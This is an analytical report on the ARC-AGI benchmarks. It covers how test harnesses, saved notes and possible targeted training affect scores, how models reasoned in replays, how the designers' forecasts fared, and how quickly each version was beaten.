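News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did too. Astra's score came from the adapter, while Sol's came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The closest figure to an adapter score for Sol is OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games. Astra is far ahead of Sol in both comparisons, so the choice of harness matters mainly for judging whether a model has beaten the test.

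The 99.9% is also the best of several results. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter score at maximum effort, and that the published version gave 99.99%. The one-point difference hardly matters here, but reporting the highest of several single runs slightly overstates a model's performance.

Critics also disagreed about who could use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW points out that it relies on documented features that any developer can use. Any customer can turn these features on for OpenAI's models, but another company has to build its own version for its own models. ARC Prize now reports the two kinds of result separately.

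### Harnesses built for the games

Harnesses made for the test, Chollet's other category, can produce high scores that mean much less. A harness from Duke University lets a model write and run Python code while it plays. Particle News reports that it raised Claude's score on one public game, tr87, from almost zero to 97.1%. On another game, Opus 4.6 with the same harness scored 0%.

The first result shows that the model could play tr87 well with suitable tools, so its failure without them wasn't simply a lack of ability. The second shows that the tools did not help with games in general. The people who built the harness could study tr87 beforehand, so some of the skill behind the 97.1% may have been theirs rather than the model's, which was Chollet's worry in 2019.

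Notes from earlier play can have an even larger effect. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that used saved notes and won all 183 levels of the public games. Bedi then gave manuals written by GPT-5.6 to Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose score rose from 37.33% to 96.42%. He was promoting his company's software, but official scorecards support several of the paper's results. A scorecard confirms that the system made those moves, but not that the game was new to it. A player who starts with a manual has much less to explore or infer, whereas ARC Prize's human baseline comes entirely from first attempts.

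Nvidia also built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW.

Researchers outside the foundation can't easily test whether such harnesses would work on unfamiliar games. According to *Schema* (2026), the hidden games are not available for general academic use, so its tests cover only the public ones.

Chollet's distinction is harder to apply to a harness that the model improves by itself. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra on the public games. In one version the agent could revise only its memory, and in another it could also write new skills and tools. The researchers report clear benefits from this self-improvement. Nobody has custom-made such a harness for ARC-AGI-3 by hand. If the agent writes its tools during its first encounter with a game, it is doing what the test is meant to measure,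 but if it keeps tools from earlier attempts at the same game, those tools are more like Bedi's manuals.

The sealed contest on Kaggle is a better check, because entrants have to run their programs on games they have never seen. For 2026, ARC Prize added two prizes for the best open-source entries partway through the season. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the three winners at the end of June but gives no scores:

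- The Duck, by Tufa Labs, came first. It gives the game to Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, as a set of Python variables. The model writes code, runs it, takes an action and looks at the result. It can view the grid as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region.
- Reki came second. It shows pictures of recent grids to Google's open model Gemma-4-31B, which answers with a description of what changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions. The model updates a written summary of what it has learned about every ten steps.
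- Forge, by Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, came third with a similar design. It could also generate several possible actions and choose among them.

The winners' experience suggests that elaborate software doesn't help much on hidden games. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and pictures. Murad's best run had all of his extra components switched off. He also found that results on the public games were a poor guide to the contest leaderboard, as one would expect if the hidden games differ from the public ones.

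The Duck drops its oldest messages when it runs out of room, much as ARC Prize's original harness did. A program can therefore use this rolling truncation and still win against others with the same limits, though the winners might have scored higher with a better memory.

### What the models wrote while they played

ARC Prize publishes replays that show each action alongside the model's reasoning. After the weak results of spring 2026, its staff reviewed 160 replays and reasoning records from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three common kinds of failure. In one, which they called "True Local Effect, False World Model", the model correctly identified what an action had done but misunderstood how that effect fit into the game. In other cases, a model dropped a correct hypothesis or kept a wrong one.

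Opus 4.8 described the games in terms of objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had described them as pictures. In the game ar25, two objects mirror each other's movements, and Opus 4.8 identified this by the fifth grid. It noted that the blue object had moved three cells left and the orange one three cells right, and that the mirror line was at column 31, but it later pursued the wrong intermediate goal.

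Opus 5 went further and wrote such relationships as equations. MindStudio, a software company, relays an example from ARC Prize's analysis, which amounts to "the centre of 4 equals twice the axis minus the centre of 5". The 4 and 5 probably stand for colours. The same formula describes the mirror in ar25, shown here with invented positions:

```
Rule:  orange = 2 × axis − blue

Blue at column 28:               orange = 2 × 31 − 28 = 34
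Blue moves 3 left, to column 25: orange = 2 × 31 − 25 = 37, so 3 right
```

A model that knows this rule can calculate where the orange object will end up without using an action to find out. A few hundred actions later, in a different puzzle, Opus 5 extended the idea to two dimensions.

Notation like this probably also helped Opus 5 under the Standard harness. The rule takes a few dozen characters, while a single grid takes 4,096, so the model could easily carry the rule forward in a note.

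Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had finished before, four of them at least as efficiently as the human baseline. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning. It saw similar behaviour in Astra, which wrote a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. The published examples are persuasive, but ARC Prize chose them and has not reported how often either model worked this way.

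Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and Live Science reports an average saving of 51.7% per level. The 96% presumably describes the adapter run, because a model that beat the human baseline on 96% of all levels could hardly have scored as low as 62.7%. Most of this efficiency doesn't show in the official score, which caps the credit for each level. Astra needed less play than people to learn the games, but it cost many times as much.

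### The suspicion of targeted training

Anthropic's best Opus score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1.5% to 30.2% in less than eight weeks. Opus 5 was developed after the format was public, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. The Decoder suggested that the company could have trained the model on similar games, using records of useful actions, failed attempts and recoveries, without seeing any hidden game. This is plausible, since practice on generated puzzles probably helped models on earlier versions of ARC-AGI, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic did it.

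The best outside evidence comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on data specific to this kind of game, though Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used.

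Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that the results did not rule out a broad improvement in reasoning. The familiar puzzle may not test novelty, and one unusual game is very little evidence of a weakness. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

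The difference in the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-3's squared formula magnifies some improvements. If a model finishes the same levels as its predecessor but takes twice as many actions as a human instead of five times as many, it gets about six times the credit without solving anything new. If Witness gives credit more evenly, the same improvement would look much smaller there.

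The puzzle whose rules Opus 5 stated before playing is more telling, because the model must have recognised the type of game. That shows prior experience with such games, but not that Anthropic had prepared the model for ARC-AGI-3, since people who play a lot of puzzle games could often guess the rules too.

The same suspicion applies to Astra, which came out later. TNW reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, initially gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as the model Astra replaced. Astra had improved greatly in some areas but got worse in others, including reasoning over long documents. That suggests its progress was narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 scores imply. But Artificial Analysis soon replaced that index with harder versions, and Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the firm's 7 September table, so the older index may have missed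 some of the improvement.

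## What the designers expected and what happened

ARC-AGI's designers have made forecasts about it since the first contest, and most can now be checked. Chollet made one of the clearest on 20 December 2024, in ARC Prize's post reporting o3's scores. He wrote that early data suggested the unreleased ARC-AGI-2 could cut o3's score to under 30% even at high compute. He thought a smart person would still score over 95% without training.

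Chollet was right about o3. ARC Prize later estimated that the preview might have scored about 4% at its low setting and 15% to 20% at its high one, and the released o3 scored 3%. His forecast for humans is harder to check because it was about a smart person, and ARC Prize has not published a score for one capable person on the whole set. People averaged 60% on the semi-private tasks. Chollet's forecast implied a gap of at least 65 points between a smart person and o3. The measured gap between the average person and the released o3 was 57 points. For the preview, the gap would have been 40 to 45 points if it had scored as high as ARC Prize thought possible at its high setting.

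o3 was then much more expensive than a human solver, but in the same post Chollet told readers to expect its abilities to become "competitive with human work within a fairly short timeline." Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro matched the lower of o3's two scores on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per task, about a tenth of what Chollet said it cost to pay a person.

He was vaguer about how long the new test would last. ARC Prize wrote that it looked forward to designing "enduring AGI benchmarks" with OpenAI and others and had already started on a third version, but gave no number of years.

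### Misses in both directions

When the designers were wrong, they had usually expected slower progress. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, they thought action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, since even a system that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize conceded that this is still true of brute-force programs but not of the best models, whose results are closer to all or nothing. Once such a model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

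*ARC Prize 2025*, which the designers published in January 2026, forecast that reaching 85% accuracy on the grid puzzles now required only engineering, but that doing so cheaply still required fundamental science and new ideas. The first part looked right within a month, when Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The second part is doubtful, because later that year a contest entry scored 91.25% with about $50 of computing. The winners may have had a new idea, but stronger open models probably account for much of the gain.

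Alberto, an outsider, predicted the timing better. In his July 2026 newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, he wrote that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. He was less accurate about how this would happen. He thought that reaching 50% now depended on a better harness, not a more intelligent model, but OpenAI's better settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3% on the public games, while Astra passed 50% on the Standard harness. He also wrote that people reliably score above 90%, whereas OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48%.

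Other people expected too much of AI. Patel suggested in 2024 that models trained on images might soon do much better, but models improved by reading the grids as digits and did far worse with pictures. Some also expected larger base models to be enough, but they were not, at least up to GPT-4.5, which scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1.

| When | Who | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Organisers of the first contest | Nobody will solve even 20 of the 100 hidden tasks | The winner solved 21 |
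| June 2024 | Chollet | Doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, but "maybe it could happen" | o3 scored 87.5% six months later |
| June 2024 | Researchers whose views Patel presented | Adding reasoning to language models will take a couple of years | OpenAI released o1-preview three months later and previewed o3 after six |
| June 2024 | Patel | Models trained on images may soon do much better | Pictures lowered scores sharply in 2025 tests |
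| December 2024 | Chollet, for ARC Prize | o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even at high compute | Released o3: 3%. Preview: about 4%, or 15% to 20% at high compute (estimates) |
| December 2024 | Chollet, for ARC Prize | A smart person would score over 95% on ARC-AGI-2 | Average person: 60%. No published score for one capable person |
| January 2026 | *ARC Prize 2025* | Accuracy on the grid puzzles needs engineering; efficiency needs new ideas | 84.6% in February; 91.25% for about $50 in the 2026 contest |
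| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize | Action efficiency will keep dividing people from AI | With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels |
| July 2026 | Alberto | On trend, ARC-AGI-3 will be saturated by the end of the year | 3 September: 99.9% with the adapter, 62.7% on the Standard harness |

Forecasts about what a high score would mean are harder to judge. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for AGI and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards it. It also noted that Nvidia's chief executive and the physicist who invented the term AGI had both recently said AGI already existed, at a time when every leading model scored below 1% on the test.

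The rapid improvement came within months. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that it was AGI, and repeated its launch statement that saturating the test would not prove AGI. This position is consistent with what Chollet said but not with Semafor's headline, since the alarm has gone off and the foundation that built it says AGI has not arrived.

On the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, Mike Knoop made the broader claim that ARC-AGI shows which abilities AI lacks before those abilities become useful in products, according to a summary of his interview in TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). AI began to do well on the first version when reasoning models appeared, he said, and on the second when models became good coding agents in November and December 2025. The second date is only approximate, because the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2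 in December 2025 was 54%. Two examples chosen in hindsight are also too few to show that the benchmark has predictive power. ARC-AGI-3 offers a fairer test, because the summary suggests in advance that a high score will probably mean agents can operate in open-ended, unfamiliar domains. Such agents would have to cope with much that the games leave out, since the games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals.

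### How long each version lasted

One way to compare the versions is to count the months from launch until an AI system reached 85%, the threshold for the grand prize on the grid puzzles.

| Version | Launch | When a system reached 85% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 20 December 2024 (o3 preview, 1,024 samples per task) | 61 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | Between 12 February 2026 (84.6%) and 9 July 2026 (92.5%) | 11 to 16 |
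| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 3 September 2026 (Astra, Provider Adapter harness) | 5 |

The range for ARC-AGI-2 is wide because Gemini 3 Deep Think's 84.6% was half a task short of the threshold. No system had beaten ARC-AGI-3 on the Standard harness as of 3 September.

Two of these lifetimes ended with runs that cost more than the foundation's $10,000 limit, which TBPN Digest says is meant to separate real progress from brute force. Exceeding the limit matters more for o3 than for Astra, because o3's cheaper run scored below 85%, whereas Astra scored higher and spent less on the adapter than on the Standard harness.

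The lifetimes keep the same order if a version's life ends when a system beats the average person, instead of at the 85% threshold. They are then 61, 10 and 5 months, and the last figure is the same on either harness. The comparison for ARC-AGI-3 is rough, because the 48% human average is OpenAI's estimate for the public games, while Astra's scores are for the semi-private ones.

The starting date matters much more. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches V3 interactive benchmark and $10K agent contest* (2025) covers the July 2025 preview, which made three games public and gave developers a month to build agents for them. AI companies could study the format for eight months before the full launch. Counted from the preview, ARC-AGI-3 lasted 13 to 14 months, about as long as ARC-AGI-2.

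Most of ARC-AGI-1's 61 months, meanwhile, passed before anyone had released a reasoning model. ARC Prize published its first tests of one on 13 September 2024. Starting the clock for all three versions on that day reverses the pattern:

```
Months from the first reasoning-model test to 85%

ARC-AGI-1   (December 2024)                     3
ARC-AGI-2   (February to July 2026)            17 to 22
ARC-AGI-3   (September 2026, adapter only)     24
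```

Measured this way, models solved the versions in the order the designers built them, and the harder ones took longer. Each new version lasted less time partly because it launched later in the development of reasoning models, when they were closer to being able to solve it.

### Why the later versions fell so fast

Prize money and the attention it attracted may not be the main reason for the progress, although the dates seem to fit. ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten through more than four years of small contests, then was beaten six months after ARC Prize offered its first million dollars. But OpenAI could not have won that money with o3, and it released o1-preview only three months after the contest began, which is very little time to develop a new kind of model. The number of contest teams also barely changed between 2024 and 2025, from 1,430 to 1,455, while the best commercial score on ARC-AGI-2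 rose from 3% to 54% during 2025.

Attention from the AI companies probably mattered more than the contest. Four of them reported ARC-AGI scores in the documents for their 2025 models, which gave them a commercial reason to improve those scores. The amount they spent on this is not public.

Practice on similar public puzzles probably helped models with ARC-AGI-2, because its format had been public since 2019. If such practice were the main cause of their fast progress, a new format should have made the next benchmark last longer. ARC-AGI-3 changed the format completely, yet it lasted no longer than ARC-AGI-2, counting from either starting date. Practice on similar games, which The Decoder suspected in Anthropic's case, could still explain some of the fast progress on ARC-AGI-3.

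A test can also become obsolete sooner because it shows companies what to fix. ARC Prize describes a feedback loop between its research questions and advances in AI, and wants its tests to direct researchers towards missing abilities. It gives them public examples and an exact score, which a company also needs to train a model by reinforcement learning. If the foundation draws attention to a weakness, it should expect companies to remove it sooner. A short lifetime is then partly a sign that the test worked as intended, though outsiders can't tell this from a company training narrowly for the score.

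General progress in AI is the other large factor. *ARC Prize 2025* notes that reasoning systems also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and got a perfect result at the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. Practice on coloured grids can't explain those results, which suggests that much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 came from better reasoning training that helped in many fields.

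The designers' choice of tasks makes general progress look more sudden than it is. They look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on each version start near zero, where they do not show how far a model is from succeeding. The scoring also gives little or no credit for partial understanding, so a model can improve for some time with almost no change in its score before the score rises quickly. This fits the all-or-nothing pattern that ARC Prize saw in Astra.

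ARC-AGI-3 lasted only a short time in good part because ARC Prize changed how the test harness lets a model keep its reasoning. The test conditions for the grid puzzles did not change in a comparable way.

According to TBPN Digest, ARC Prize's view in July 2025 was that progress was limited by a lack of new ideas, not computing power. On this view, a model that failed at something people could do was missing an insight that more scale would not supply. Results from the following year do not settle whether ARC Prize was right. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 16% to above 90% with models that still reasoned at length before answering, as o3 had. But the companies have not said what they changed in training, and their models may contain new ideas that outsiders have not seen.

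### Plans for a fourth and fifth version

By March 2026, the foundation had started work on ARC-AGI-4 and planned ARC-AGI-5, according to TBPN Digest. It intended to release one version a year for the next two years if progress in AI warranted it, which would mean ARC-AGI-4 in 2027 and ARC-AGI-5 in 2028, but it did not commit to fixed dates. The foundation also advertised for an engineer whose duties included early work on ARC-AGI-4, according to the advert reproduced in Zero G Talent's *Platform Engineer*. A summary by gkamradt_, in *Platform Engineer*, adds the technical groundwork for ARC-AGI-5.

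The foundation had not released a fourth version when Case and Danger wrote their 2026 paper on AlexNot. They found no official release material for it but described it as a test of open-ended innovation, which matches the foundation's own statements. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* says only humans can do open-ended innovation and discovery. After Astra's results, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test for these abilities and considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves or their successors.

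Either subject would be harder to score than the earlier versions. A grid puzzle has one accepted answer and a game has a last level, but an innovation has no predetermined answer to check against. It is also unclear how such a test would stay easy for ordinary people, as every version so far was meant to be. People can improvise in everyday life, but far fewer could make a discovery in a 90-minute session at a test centre.
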